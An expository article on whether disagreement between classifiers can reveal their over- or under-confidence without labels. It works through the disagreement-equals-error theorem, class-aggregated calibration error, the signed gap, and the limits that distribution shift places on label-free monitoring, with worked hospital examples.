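# Model disagreement and calibration: can disagreement between classifiers reveal over- and under-confidence?

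## Disagreement, confidence and the question that connects them

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Developers train it on examples whose correct classes, called labels, they already have, then measure its error rate on further labelled examples before putting it to use. The measured error rate stays informative only while new inputs resemble the old ones, and often they stop doing so. A hospital might buy a different scanner, or the share of its patients over eighty might rise from 20% to 45%. Such changes cause a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

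*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes the difference between data shifts that make a classifier worse and those that do not, because a monitor that reacts to every change soon becomes a nuisance. Labels would show whether a given shift has done harm, but they may cost money, require a specialist's time, or not exist yet. One task in the paper is predicting whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, so the full set of labels for today's patients will not be available for two weeks. In other applications, nobody ever produces the labels.

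The inputs, however, are available at once, and so are the predictions of as many models as one cares to run. This is the reason for comparing models. Suppose a hospital trains a second classifier for the same task and runs both on 1,000 new patients. If the two predict different classes for 80 of them, their disagreement is 8%, and nobody had to find out which model was right. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, write the two quantities in parallel. For models $h$ and $h'$, an input $X$ and its label $Y$,

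$$\text{error}(h) = P(h(X) \neq Y), \qquad \text{disagreement}(h, h') = P(h(X) \neq h'(X)).$$

A second model has taken the place of the label, and nothing else in the formula has changed.

Using disagreement as a substitute for error can be badly misleading. If two models each err on 10% of inputs, they can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. Disagreement is 20% when the models never err on the same input, and 0% when they give the same wrong answers on the same inputs, because it does not count these shared errors. Conversely, if two models disagree on 10% of inputs, their error rates must add up to at least 10%, but there is no upper limit on either rate.

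### Votes, probabilities and temperature

Monitors often use more than two models. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models trained for the same task, most simply by counting their votes. If seven of ten models predict that a patient will survive, survival has a vote share of 0.7. With two classes, the vote share determines how many pairs of models disagree on each input, from none when the vote is ten to nil to the most possible when it is five to five.

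Most classifiers also assign a probability to each class. A model that gives survival 0.8 and death 0.2 predicts survival, and its confidence is 0.8, the probability of the class it predicts. Averaging these probabilities over an ensemble gives a confidence for the ensemble as a whole.

The models' average confidence is different from their vote share, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. If three models each give survival a probability of 0.55, their average confidence is 0.55 but their vote share is 1, because the vote counts only the class each model predicts and ignores the probability. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, criticize the usual count of disagreements for the same reason. In their example, two models give a class a probability of 0.99 and a third gives it 0.2. When there are many classes, 0.2 can still be the third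 model's highest probability, and the count then treats all three as agreeing. The paper instead studies divergence disagreement, a distance between the models' full probability outputs. One such distance is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with no overlap. For two models that give survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.55, it is about 0.44, although both predict survival.

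Confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. If only 70 are correct, the model is over-confident at that level, and if 90 are, it is under-confident. The same test applies to vote shares. Among patients for whom seven models in ten predict survival, about seven in ten should survive.

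Temperature scaling, the standard way to correct a model's probabilities, divides the raw scores behind them by a single number $T$, the temperature. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the same result can be obtained without the raw scores, by raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the sum so that the results add up to 1. With $T = 2$, the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.67 and 0.33. With $T = 0.5$, they become 0.94 and 0.06. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the predicted class never changes because the largest probability stays the largest. Practitioners normally choose the $T$ that makes the labels in a fresh set of labelled examples most probable.

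Rescaling can therefore make every model in an ensemble anything from barely confident to nearly certain without changing a single vote, so the vote shares and the disagreement between predicted classes stay the same. Disagreement measured by a divergence does change. At $T = 2$, the distance of 0.44 between the two models above shrinks to about 0.32. Whether over-confidence shows up in disagreement therefore depends on which confidence one means and how one measures disagreement.

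### Measuring calibration

A two-class classifier predicts whichever class has the larger probability, so its confidence always lies between 0.5 and 1. If we already know the outcomes for 100 patients, we can sort the classifier's predictions for them into three bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
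| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 to 0.67 | 20 | 0.60 | 14 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 0.67 to 0.83 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| 0.83 to 1.00 | 50 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | +0.11 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average size of the last column, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

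Here that gives 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.09.

ECE doesn't show whether a classifier is over- or under-confident, because it adds both kinds of error together regardless of sign. The classifier in the table is under-confident when it is unsure and over-confident when it is sure. If we keep the signs, these errors partly cancel. Average confidence is 0.82 and accuracy is 0.77, so the classifier is over-confident by 0.05 overall. Determining whether a model is over- or under-confident therefore requires the signed difference between confidence and accuracy, preferably for each bin.

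ECE also depends on where the bins are drawn, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) lists among the most common complaints about the metric. Merging the two lower bins of the table lowers ECE from 0.09 to 0.06 without changing any prediction, because their errors nearly cancel inside the new bin. Pavlovic also describes a degenerate case in which a model always predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.7. On ten pictures, seven of them cats, this model has an ECE of 0. The members of an ensemble of such models would never disagree, and the ensemble would be wrong 30% of the time. Its averaged probabilities would be calibrated, but its vote share of 1 for "cat" would be over-confident by 0.3.

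ECE measures calibration only for the class a model predicts. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, distinguish this from class-wise calibration, a stricter notion that applies to each class separately. Among all inputs to which the model gives class A a probability of 0.3, whether or not it predicts A, class A should be correct 30% of the time, and the same must hold for every other class. Jiang and colleagues introduce a third notion, class-aggregated calibration, which pools the classes. Across all cases in which any class received a probability of 0.3, those classes taken together should be correct 30% of the time. The class-aggregated calibration error (CACE) is the weighted average distance from this standard.

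Small examples show how the notions come apart. Suppose a model gives the same probabilities to each of 100 inputs, 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to C, and the labels turn out to be A for 60 inputs, B for 10 and C for 30. Calibration of the predicted class is perfect, with an ECE of 0. The two remaining classes are each off by 0.2, so class-wise calibration fails, and so does the pooled kind, with a CACE of 0.4. (Each input enters CACE once for every class, so its values do not share a scale with ECE.)

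Pooling can also hide faults. Suppose a model with two classes predicts A with confidence 0.7 for 100 inputs and is right on 80, then predicts B with confidence 0.7 for another 100 and is right on 60. It is right on 140 of 200, or 70%, so it passes the pooled test, although it is under-confident about A and over-confident about B. Jiang and colleagues remark in an appendix that the class-wise and pooled notions are identical when there are only two classes, but this example shows that the claim does not hold in general. With two classes, the pooled notion is equivalent to calibration of the predicted class.

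Few people outside this literature measure CACE, but it matters here because Jiang and colleagues' theorem uses it to relate disagreement to error. They apply it to vote shares, so a low ECE for a model's own probabilities is little evidence that the theorem's condition holds.

### Error rate, alarm or verdict

People who monitor a classifier without labels may be after different things, and papers on disagreement do not always say which.

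They may want to know the error rate itself. For example, if the classifier was wrong on 6% of patients last year, they may want the figure for this month. Disagreement can provide it only if it equals the error rate or has a stable relation to it that they can work out beforehand.

An alarm needs much less, because it only compares this week's disagreement with the values recorded on familiar data and gives a yes or a no. If two models have always disagreed on 5% to 7% of patients and now disagree on 12%, something has probably changed, and the alarm doesn't depend on whether the error rate is 8%, 12% or 20%. Schirmer and colleagues make the same point about detecting shifted inputs, which they say does not require "a solid link to test error". Nguyen and colleagues emphasise the harder part, which is avoiding an alarm when the data change but the classifier still performs well.

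The third possible aim is to judge whether the classifier's confidence is still reliable, for example whether a doctor can still take a confidence of 0.95 at face value. The error rate alone is not enough to judge this. A model that errs on 20% of inputs at an average confidence of 0.80 may be perfectly calibrated, while one that errs on 5% at an average confidence of 0.99 is over-confident by four percentage points. An alarm is not enough either, because confidence might have fallen in step with accuracy.

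Disagreement between models can reveal over-confidence without labels if the disagreement rate equals the error rate. For example, if two models disagree on 15% of inputs, their accuracy would be 85%, and an average confidence of 0.95 would make them over-confident by ten points. But the theorem of Jiang and colleagues guarantees that average disagreement equals average error only when the ensemble's vote shares are themselves calibrated, in the pooled sense, on the data in question. The method therefore assumes one kind of calibration in order to test another. Jiang and colleagues concede that without prior grounds for this assumption, one would need labelled data to check it, which defeats the purpose.

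It is also unsafe to check calibration once, before the shift, and rely on the result afterwards. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that an ensemble's calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when a monitor's operators would be looking at its output.

### The open question

Schirmer and colleagues closed their 2023 paper by leaving the relation between calibration and disagreement to others. Future work, they suggested, might look at the link more closely and "sketch how model over- and under confidence affects disagreement". Their wording runs in one direction, from confidence to disagreement. Someone with a classifier in use and no labels has to reason the other way, so the question has two halves:

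- How does miscalibration change disagreement?
- Can one infer miscalibration from disagreement?

Researchers can study how miscalibration changes disagreement in controlled experiments with fully labelled data. They can deliberately make models more or less confident, then measure the resulting calibration and disagreement. They have to say whether they changed the models' probabilities or their votes, because temperature scaling alters only the probabilities and doesn't change the ordinary count of disagreements.

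Inferring miscalibration from disagreement is harder than predicting disagreement from miscalibration. Solving the second problem would not automatically solve the first, because different patterns of error can produce the same disagreement rate. For example, two pairs of models might each have a 10% disagreement rate, with one of the two models right whenever they disagree. If the models in the first pair also make the same errors on another 5% of inputs, their average error rate is 10%. If the models in the second pair make the same errors on another 20%, their average error rate is 25%. Agreement is a much weaker sign of correctness in the second pair, but a monitor without labels would show 10% disagreement for both.

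## Theory: what the gap between error and disagreement says about confidence

Error minus disagreement is zero for the first of those two pairs of models and 15 percentage points for the second. The signed gap is this difference averaged over many models. Its relation to confidence follows almost entirely from the definitions of error and disagreement.

The models must come from a common source, which Jiang and colleagues take to be a training procedure with some randomness, such as in the network's starting values or the order of the training examples. Each run independently produces a model. The vote share of a class for a given input is the fraction of all possible runs whose model predicts that class. A real ensemble of ten or a hundred models only approximates this fraction. Mean error is an average over runs, and mean disagreement is an average over pairs of runs.

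### Why calibrated votes make the two rates equal

The theorem of Jiang and colleagues is that if the vote shares are calibrated on some body of data, then on that data

$$\mathbb{E}_{h,h'}[\text{disagreement}(h,h')] = \mathbb{E}_{h}[\text{error}(h)].$$

They call this the Generalization Disagreement Equality, or disagreement equality for short. It holds for any kind of model and any source of randomness. It also holds on data that differs from the training data, as long as the vote shares are calibrated on the new data too.

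The proof is short when there are two classes. Suppose we take all the inputs for which a fraction $q$ of the models predicts class A and the remaining $1-q$ predicts B. Two independent models disagree if the first predicts A and the second B, or the other way round. Each case has probability $q(1-q)$, so their expected disagreement is $2q(1-q)$.

The error rate depends on the labels. If the vote shares are calibrated, a fraction $q$ of these inputs belongs to A, and a fraction $1-q$ of the models gets each of them wrong. The other $1-q$ of the inputs belongs to B, and a fraction $q$ of the models gets each of those wrong. The error rate is therefore $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement rate. Since the two rates are equal at every value of $q$, they are also equal over the whole dataset.

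If 70% of the models predict survival for each patient in a group and 70% of the group survives, the disagreement rate and the average error rate of a single model are both 42%. The majority vote would be wrong for only 30% of the group, so a hospital that acts on the majority vote should not use the disagreement rate to estimate its error rate.

Error and disagreement are equal across the group but usually not for an individual patient. The models' expected disagreement is 42% for every patient, but 30% of the models are wrong about a patient who survives and 70% are wrong about one who dies. Nakkiran and Bansal reported the near-equality in 2020 for models trained on separate data. As Jiang and colleagues recount, a significant fraction of inputs in that work had more disagreement than error and another fraction had more error than disagreement. Calibration explains why these differences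 cancelled out. The finding contradicted a simpler explanation that Nakkiran and Bansal had considered, in which error and disagreement match on each input because every input is either so easy that all models get it right or so hard that they all guess at random.

When there are more than two classes, pooled calibration is enough. For each possible vote share $q$, let $B(q)$ be the average number of classes per input that receive that share, and $A(q)$ the average number that receive it and are also correct. Whenever the correct class has a vote share of $q$, a fraction $1-q$ of the models is wrong. Similarly, a model votes for a class with share $q$ with probability $q$, and a second model then votes differently with probability $1-q$. Hence

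$$\text{error} = \sum_q (1-q)\,A(q), \qquad \text{disagreement} = \sum_q (1-q)\,q\,B(q).$$

Pooled calibration means that $A(q) = q\,B(q)$ for every $q$, which makes the two sums identical.

Calibration of the predicted class alone does not guarantee that mean error equals mean disagreement. In the earlier example, 100 inputs all receive scores of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, and the correct label is A for 60 of them, B for 10 and C for 30. If the scores are vote shares, their ECE is 0, but mean error is 58% and mean disagreement is 54%.

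### Disagreement as a self-predicted error

Kirsch and Gal prove the theorem more simply by interpreting disagreement as the ensemble's prediction of its own error. Let $v_k$ be the vote share of class $k$ on some input. If the correct class were drawn at random from the vote shares, a randomly chosen model would be right with probability $\sum_k v_k^2$. Two independent models agree with the same probability, because the second model's vote is also a random draw from the vote shares. Disagreement is therefore the error rate the models would have if their vote shares were the true probabilities.

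In their example, class A occurs with probability 0.7, but the model gives it only 0.2. A prediction sampled from the model's probabilities is correct with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, while the model's self-predicted accuracy is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. An ensemble with these vote shares would have a mean error of 62% and a mean disagreement of 32%.

The rest of the proof follows from restating pooled calibration in terms of two quantities that vary from input to input: the vote share of the correct class, and the vote share of a class drawn from the votes. Kirsch and Gal show that pooled calibration is equivalent to these two quantities having the same distribution. Actual accuracy, the mean of the first, therefore equals self-predicted accuracy, the mean of the second.

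This argument applies equally to a single classifier that gives calibrated probabilities and draws its answer at random from them, as Jiang and colleagues also remark. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the theorem's "disagreement" measures total uncertainty, including ambiguity that every model recognizes. Ten identical copies of a model that gives survival 0.7 and death 0.3 still have a self-predicted error of 42%. Self-predicted error comes entirely from differences between models only when each model casts a definite vote, as in the ordinary count of disagreements.

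### How far miscalibration can separate them

Subtracting the two sums above gives

$$\text{error} - \text{disagreement} = \sum_q (1-q)\,\bigl[A(q) - q\,B(q)\bigr].$$

The class-aggregated calibration error, CACE, is the sum of $|A(q) - q\,B(q)|$ over all values of $q$. Since $1-q$ is never more than 1, the gap cannot exceed CACE in either direction. This is the second theorem of Jiang and colleagues, and it implies that the equality holds approximately for ensembles that are approximately calibrated. Kirsch and Gal obtain the same bound by comparing accuracies instead of errors, which replaces $1-q$ with $q$. They also show that CACE is at most 2, whereas Jiang and colleagues had given the number of classes as its upper bound.

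The bound can be halved. Every input has one correct class and its vote shares add up to 1, so the deviations $A(q) - q\,B(q)$ sum to zero. Replacing the weight $1-q$ with $\tfrac12 - q$ therefore leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The new weights are at most ½ in absolute value, so the gap is at most half of CACE.

Even so, the bound can be much larger than the actual gap. In the three-class example, CACE is 0.4 and half of it is 0.2, but the gap is 0.04. Deviations often cancel in the gap, but the absolute values in CACE prevent them from cancelling there. Both Jiang and colleagues and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), which presents the same theory, reported that CACE was larger than the gaps they measured. Kirsch and Gal found that calibration errors grew with disagreement while the gap levelled off, so the bound does not account for the gap's behaviour.

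Estimates of CACE can also be too low, because researchers sort vote shares into bins and coarse bins can hide deviations. A single bin from 0 to 1 would give a CACE of zero for any ensemble, however large the gap between its error and disagreement. The gap can therefore exceed the estimated CACE, since the bound is guaranteed only for the exact value.

### What the sign means

Like ECE, CACE discards signs. The gap keeps them. Let $p_k$ be the true probability that class $k$ is correct for an input. A randomly chosen model is then wrong with probability $1 - \sum_k v_k p_k$, and two models disagree with probability $1 - \sum_k v_k^2$. Subtracting the second from the first and averaging over inputs gives

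$$\text{signed gap} = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\bigl[v_k\,(v_k - p_k)\bigr].$$

This follows from the definitions in Jiang et al. and in Kirsch and Gal, without any assumption about calibration. If every input has one settled label, $p_k$ is 0 or 1, and averaging it over inputs with the same votes doesn't change the result. The difference $v_k - p_k$ is positive when the share of votes for class $k$ is higher than the probability that $k$ is the correct label.

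When there are two classes, write $v$ for the vote share of the favoured class and $p$ for its true probability. The contribution of an input simplifies to

$$(2v - 1)(v - p).$$

The first factor is the margin of the vote, which is 0 when the vote splits evenly and 1 when it is unanimous. The second is the vote's over-confidence. A positive gap therefore means that the votes are over-confident on average, where the average gives lopsided votes more weight than close ones. In Kirsch and Gal's example, the favoured class has $v = 0.8$ and $p = 0.3$, so the margin is 0.6 and the over-confidence is 0.5. Their product is 0.30, the difference between the 62% error and the 32% disagreement.

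Because of this weighting, over-confidence of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the gap at a vote share of 0.6 but 0.16 at 0.9. If the vote splits evenly, the contribution is zero regardless of the true outcomes. Suppose half the models predict survival for each of 100 patients, and all 100 survive. The vote share of 0.5 is badly under-confident, but error and disagreement are both 50%.

Over-confidence can also move the gap further than under-confidence can. An input that every model gets wrong contributes +1. With two classes, the most negative contribution is only −0.125, which occurs when three quarters of the models predict a class that is certain to be correct. Error is then 25% and disagreement 37.5%. With $K$ classes the limit is $-(K-1)/(4K)$, so disagreement can never exceed mean error by 25 points or more. A few unanimous mistakes can therefore hide under-confidence on many other inputs. With two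 classes, one such mistake offsets eight inputs with the largest possible under-confidence.

When there are many classes, the sign of the gap does not reliably show whether the top prediction is over-confident. Suppose the vote shares are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 while the true probabilities are 0.55, 0.1 and 0.35. The votes are slightly under-confident about the top class, yet the gap is +0.07 because the runner-up's vote share is far above its true probability.

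The formula contains only vote shares and true probabilities, so temperature scaling has no effect on the gap.

One way to use this relation is to assume a particular pattern of over-confidence. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, study models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled data while in use. When the adjustment goes wrong, such a model tends to assign most inputs to a few classes with growing confidence. Instead of training several models, they compare the model's prediction with its predictions when random parts of it are switched off. Their theorem supposes that one over-confident class is correct $a$ times as often as its vote share implies, with $a \le 1$, and every other class $b$ times as often, with $b \ge 1$. The equality then becomes

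$$\text{error} = b \times \text{disagreement} - C,$$

where $C$ depends on $a$, $b$ and the votes for the over-confident class.

For example, suppose 80% of the votes go to A on every input, but A is correct for only half of the inputs. Then $a$ is 0.625, $b$ is 2.5 and disagreement is 32%. Multiplying the disagreement by $b$ gives 80%, and subtracting $C = 0.30$ gives the true error of 50%. Lee and colleagues' practical method omits $C$ for lack of information and estimates $b$ from how unevenly the predictions are spread over the classes. It therefore loses the theorem's guarantee, and its correction depends on an assumption about over-confidence that does not come from disagreement.

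A result about bias and variance contains the disagreement equality as a special case. In *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023) measure an ensemble's squared bias on an input as the squared distance between its average output and the correct answer. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual models' outputs from that average. If each model picks a single class, variance equals expected disagreement, and squared bias plus variance equals twice the expected error. Averaged over inputs, squared bias minus variance is then twice the signed gap between error and disagreement, so squared bias equals variance exactly when error equals disagreement. The result also covers models that output probabilities, for which perfect calibration leaves squared bias somewhat larger than variance. This excess disappears as the models' outputs approach certainty.

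### Equality without calibration

Calibrated votes imply a gap of zero, but the gap can also be zero when votes are miscalibrated, because over-confidence in one group of inputs can cancel under-confidence in another. The following example has two classes, and within each group the favoured class has the same vote share for every input.

| Group | Share of inputs | Vote share | How often correct | Mean error | Mean disagreement | Signed gap |
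| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over-confident | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.18 | +0.16 |
| Under-confident | 2/3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| All inputs | 1 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |

Error and disagreement are exactly equal over the whole data set, even though every vote share is off by 0.2. CACE is 0.4, so the miscalibration would be obvious to anyone who had the labels. The models are equally accurate in both groups, but disagreement is more than twice as high in the second, so anyone who used disagreement to find the inputs on which the models do worst would wrongly pick the second group.

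In the bottom row, the favoured class has a plain average vote share of 0.77 but is correct 83% of the time, so the votes are under-confident overall even though the gap is zero. Changing the group sizes to 40% and 60% makes the gap +0.016, but the votes are still under-confident by 0.04 in the plain average. A positive gap therefore means that over-confidence prevails once each vote is weighted by its margin, but the plain average vote share may still be too low.

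Jiang and colleagues give a similar counterexample in an appendix. Half of their inputs have a vote share of 0.9 for the favoured class, and the other half 0.8. If the favoured class is correct 75% of the time in the first half and always in the second, error and disagreement are both 25%. They note that infinitely many other combinations of true frequencies would also make the two equal. Finding that error equals disagreement is therefore consistent with calibration but is weak evidence for it.

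### How one pair can stand for all of them

Someone monitoring a classifier often has only two trained models. Ensembles of two are badly calibrated. Jiang and colleagues measured a CACE above 0.4 for them on a standard image data set, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 for ensembles of 100. Yet the rate at which a single pair disagreed was close to the error rate, which they found surprising.

The theorem requires the vote shares over all possible training runs to be calibrated, which explains part of the puzzle. The two models are a sample of those runs. Mean disagreement is defined as the average over all pairs of runs, so a randomly drawn pair gives an unbiased estimate of it, however poor the two models would be as an ensemble.

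Suppose again that 70% of all possible models predict survival for each patient in a group, and that 70% of the patients survive. Two models picked at random both predict survival for 49% of these patients, both predict death for 9%, and disagree for 42%. When both predict survival, the vote share for survival is 1, but only 70% of those patients survive. With only two votes, the share can be 0, ½ or 1, but not 0.7. The pair's CACE is 0.42, even though its expected disagreement and the mean error rate are both 42%.

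*Explaining generalization in deep learning* suggests as a possible explanation that ensembles of five to ten networks are already reasonably calibrated. The absence of bias does not depend on this, but it does require comparing different models with each other. Computing $1 - \sum_k v_k^2$ from the votes of a small ensemble also compares each model with itself, which always counts as an agreement. For the pair above, this would give 21% instead of 42%. With $n$ models, multiplying by $n/(n-1)$ corrects it.

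An unbiased estimate can still be a noisy one, and here the theory is less complete. Jiang and colleagues assume that no pair's disagreement exceeds $\kappa$ times the sum of its two error rates, where $\kappa$ lies between ½ and 1. If the disagreement equality also holds, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{disagreement}) \le 2\kappa^2\,\text{Var}(\text{error}) + (4\kappa^2 - 1)\,(\text{mean error})^2.$$

The assumption is always true at $\kappa = 1$, but the bound is almost useless there because, at a mean error of 10%, it allows pairs to vary with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. At $\kappa = ½$ the second term vanishes and pairs vary less than single models do. Jiang and colleagues think the real value lies between these two, but call their discussion preliminary.

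A better explanation may come from how errors vary between runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks at each of four training lengths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After the longest training, knowing whether a network got one picture wrong barely helped predict whether it would get another wrong. The networks' accuracies on the 10,000 test pictures had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and most of this small spread came from the choice of pictures. Jordan estimated that the variance in accuracy on the underlying population was about 20 times smaller than on the test pictures.

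If disagreements on different inputs are also independent, they average out in the same way. For a pair with an expected disagreement of 10%, the measured disagreement on 10,000 inputs would then vary by about 0.3 percentage points. But Jordan also found that this pattern does not hold when the test data differ from the training data, and that networks from separate runs then differ substantially in their underlying accuracy. A single pair is therefore least dependable after a distribution shift, and it would be better for a monitor to average over several pairs.

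### The need for labels

Kirsch and Gal mainly object that the method is circular, because checking calibration requires labels, and anyone who has the labels can count the errors directly. The CACE bound has the same problem, since computing CACE also requires labels. Calibration measured on older data is no substitute, because calibration worsened markedly under distribution shift in Kirsch and Gal's experiments.

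A change in the mix of inputs can break calibration even if the models and each kind of input stay the same. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) notes that calibration depends on the data distribution, and that models calibrated on their own domains may not be calibrated where those domains overlap. The ageing hospital population shows how this affects a monitor. Suppose the predicted outcome has a vote share of 0.8 for every patient, and is correct for 60% of patients over eighty and 85% of the rest. When patients over eighty make up 20% of the total, the prediction is correct 80% of the time, and error and disagreement are both 32%. When their share rises to 45%, the prediction is correct only about 74% of the time. Mean error rises to about 36%, but disagreement stays at 32% because no vote has changed.

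According to Kirsch and Gal, Jiang and colleagues added their concession about labels to the final version of their paper after reading a preprint of this objection. Jiang and colleagues maintain that on data like the training data "it seems like we may be able to assume calibration for granted". This is a reasonable defence of the theorem as an explanation of why error and disagreement match on such data, but it is little help for monitoring, where operators mainly worry about data that no longer resemble the training data.

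Disagreement can still rank models by accuracy when calibration fails. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting performance on shifted data, calculated CACE on two shifted image collections and found it much higher than on the original images. Agreement between models still ranked them by accuracy almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.926 on one collection and 0.979 on the other, and the higher correlation occurred where calibration was worse. A ranking only requires that models with more errors also disagree more. Disagreement would correctly rank three models with error rates of 20%, 30% and 40% and disagreement of 5%, 10% and 15%, although the gap between error and disagreement ranges from 15 to 25 points. The ranking would identify the best of the three but would not show how over-confident any of them is.

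## Theory: what disagreement reveals when there are no labels

Suppose there are two classes and, on every input, 90% of an ensemble's models predict one class and 10% predict the other. Two models picked at random then disagree on 18% of the inputs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), regardless of how often the majority is correct. If the majority is correct on 95% of the inputs, the vote shares are slightly under-confident and the models' mean error is 14%. If it is correct on only 60%, the vote shares are badly over-confident and the mean error is 42%.

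The signed gap between error and disagreement is −4 points in one case and +24 in the other, so it would distinguish them, but computing it requires labels. Without labels, inferring from disagreement whether the models are over- or under-confident requires an extra assumption about the models or the data.

### Why no method works for every shift

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same difficulty affects every method of estimating accuracy without labels. Even someone who knew everything about the familiar data, including the labels, and everything about the new data except the labels could work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if that knowledge also determined how probable each class is for each new input. In general it doesn't, so no method can work for every kind of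 shift.

Their example uses two overlapping bell curves, but a blood test with two possible results illustrates the same point with simpler arithmetic. Suppose half the patients in an intensive care unit die. The test result is high for 90% of those who die and 30% of those who survive, so 60% of all results are high. A classifier that uses only this test predicts death with 0.75 confidence after a high result and survival with 0.875 confidence after a low one. Both confidence levels match the true frequencies, and the classifier is right for 80% of patients.

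Some months later, 75% of results are high. Perhaps the unit now admits different patients, but a high result still carries the same risk of death (covariate shift). Or perhaps more patients are dying, but the test still comes back high for 90% of those who die and 30% of those who survive (label shift). In that case 75% of patients must be dying, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

| | Familiar patients | New patients, covariate shift | New patients, label shift |
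| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High test results | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Deaths | 50% | 59% | 75% |
| Mean confidence | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The classifier is still calibrated if the cause is covariate shift, but under-confident by 7 points if it is label shift. If the share of high results had instead fallen to 45%, label shift would have made it over-confident by 7 points. Running more models on the test results wouldn't tell us which shift occurred, because the results are the same under both explanations, and so are all the models' predictions, confidences and disagreements.

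A method can still estimate accuracy after a shift if its assumption holds there. Garg and colleagues use labelled familiar data to choose a confidence threshold, then estimate accuracy as the share of new inputs with confidence above it. This depends on the relation between confidence and accuracy still holding after the shift, just as the disagreement equality depends on calibrated vote shares.

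### The one verdict that needs no assumption

Disagreement can sometimes prove over-confidence by itself. Two models that predict different classes for an input cannot both be right. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the inputs, at most half of their predictions on those inputs are correct, so

$$\text{mean accuracy} \le 1 - \frac{d}{2}.$$

Two models that disagree on 20% of inputs have a mean accuracy of at most 0.90, because at most one of them can be right on each of those inputs. If their mean confidence is 0.95, they are over-confident by at least 0.05 on average, whatever the labels are. The only assumption is that every input has a single correct class, so the argument would fail for a scan that doctors could rightly label both "tumour" and "cyst".

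This conclusion is exact for the inputs on which the models ran, but even a calibrated model's accuracy can fall below its mean confidence by chance. On 1,000 independent patients, the accuracy of a calibrated model with a mean confidence of 0.95 would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so a shortfall of five points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The test's main weakness is that it misses a lot of over-confidence. If the disagreement equality holds, two models that disagree on 20% of inputs have an accuracy of 0.80. A confidence of 0.95 is then 0.15 too high, but the limit proves only 0.05 of that excess. A confidence of 0.88 is 0.08 too high, and the limit proves none of it. In general, when disagreement equals error, the test can detect only over-confidence greater than half the error rate.

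Applying the limit to part of the data can reveal over-confidence that the full data doesn't. Suppose two models disagree on 6% of all inputs and have a mean confidence of 0.95. Their mean accuracy could be as high as 0.97, so the limit doesn't establish whether they are over-confident. Suppose they also disagree on 4% of the inputs for which both have a confidence of at least 0.99. Their mean accuracy on these inputs is at most 0.98, so on average they are over-confident there by at least one percentage point.

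Selecting the group by disagreement itself would be a mistake. With two classes, exactly one of two disagreeing models is right, so their mean accuracy on the inputs where they disagree is always 0.5, while their confidence is never below 0.5 and usually above it. Even perfectly calibrated models are therefore over-confident on these inputs, which is offset by under-confidence on the inputs where they agree.

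The limit also doesn't show which of the two models is over-confident. With 20% disagreement, one model might always be right and the other right on 80% of inputs. If both have a confidence of 0.95, the first is under-confident by 0.05 and the second is over-confident by 0.15. This matters less for two runs of the same training procedure, because the mean over many pairs describes the typical run.

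When there are more than two models, the largest vote share gives a tighter limit. If seven of ten models predict survival and three predict death, at most seven can be right. Averaging over inputs gives

$$\text{mean accuracy} \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_k v_k\bigr],$$

where $v_k$ is again the vote share of class $k$. If every vote splits seven to three, mean accuracy cannot exceed 0.70. The limit for pairs is looser. With this split, 47% of pairs disagree on each input, which gives a limit of only 0.77. Nobody can improve on the limit of 0.70 without labels, because the most popular class might be correct every time.

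For the same reason, this test cannot prove that an ensemble's combined prediction is over-confident. If every vote splits seven to three, the individual models are wrong at least 30% of the time on average, but the majority might always be right. A hospital that acts on the majority vote can use the test to check the individual models' probabilities, but not its confidence in that vote.

### Shared errors

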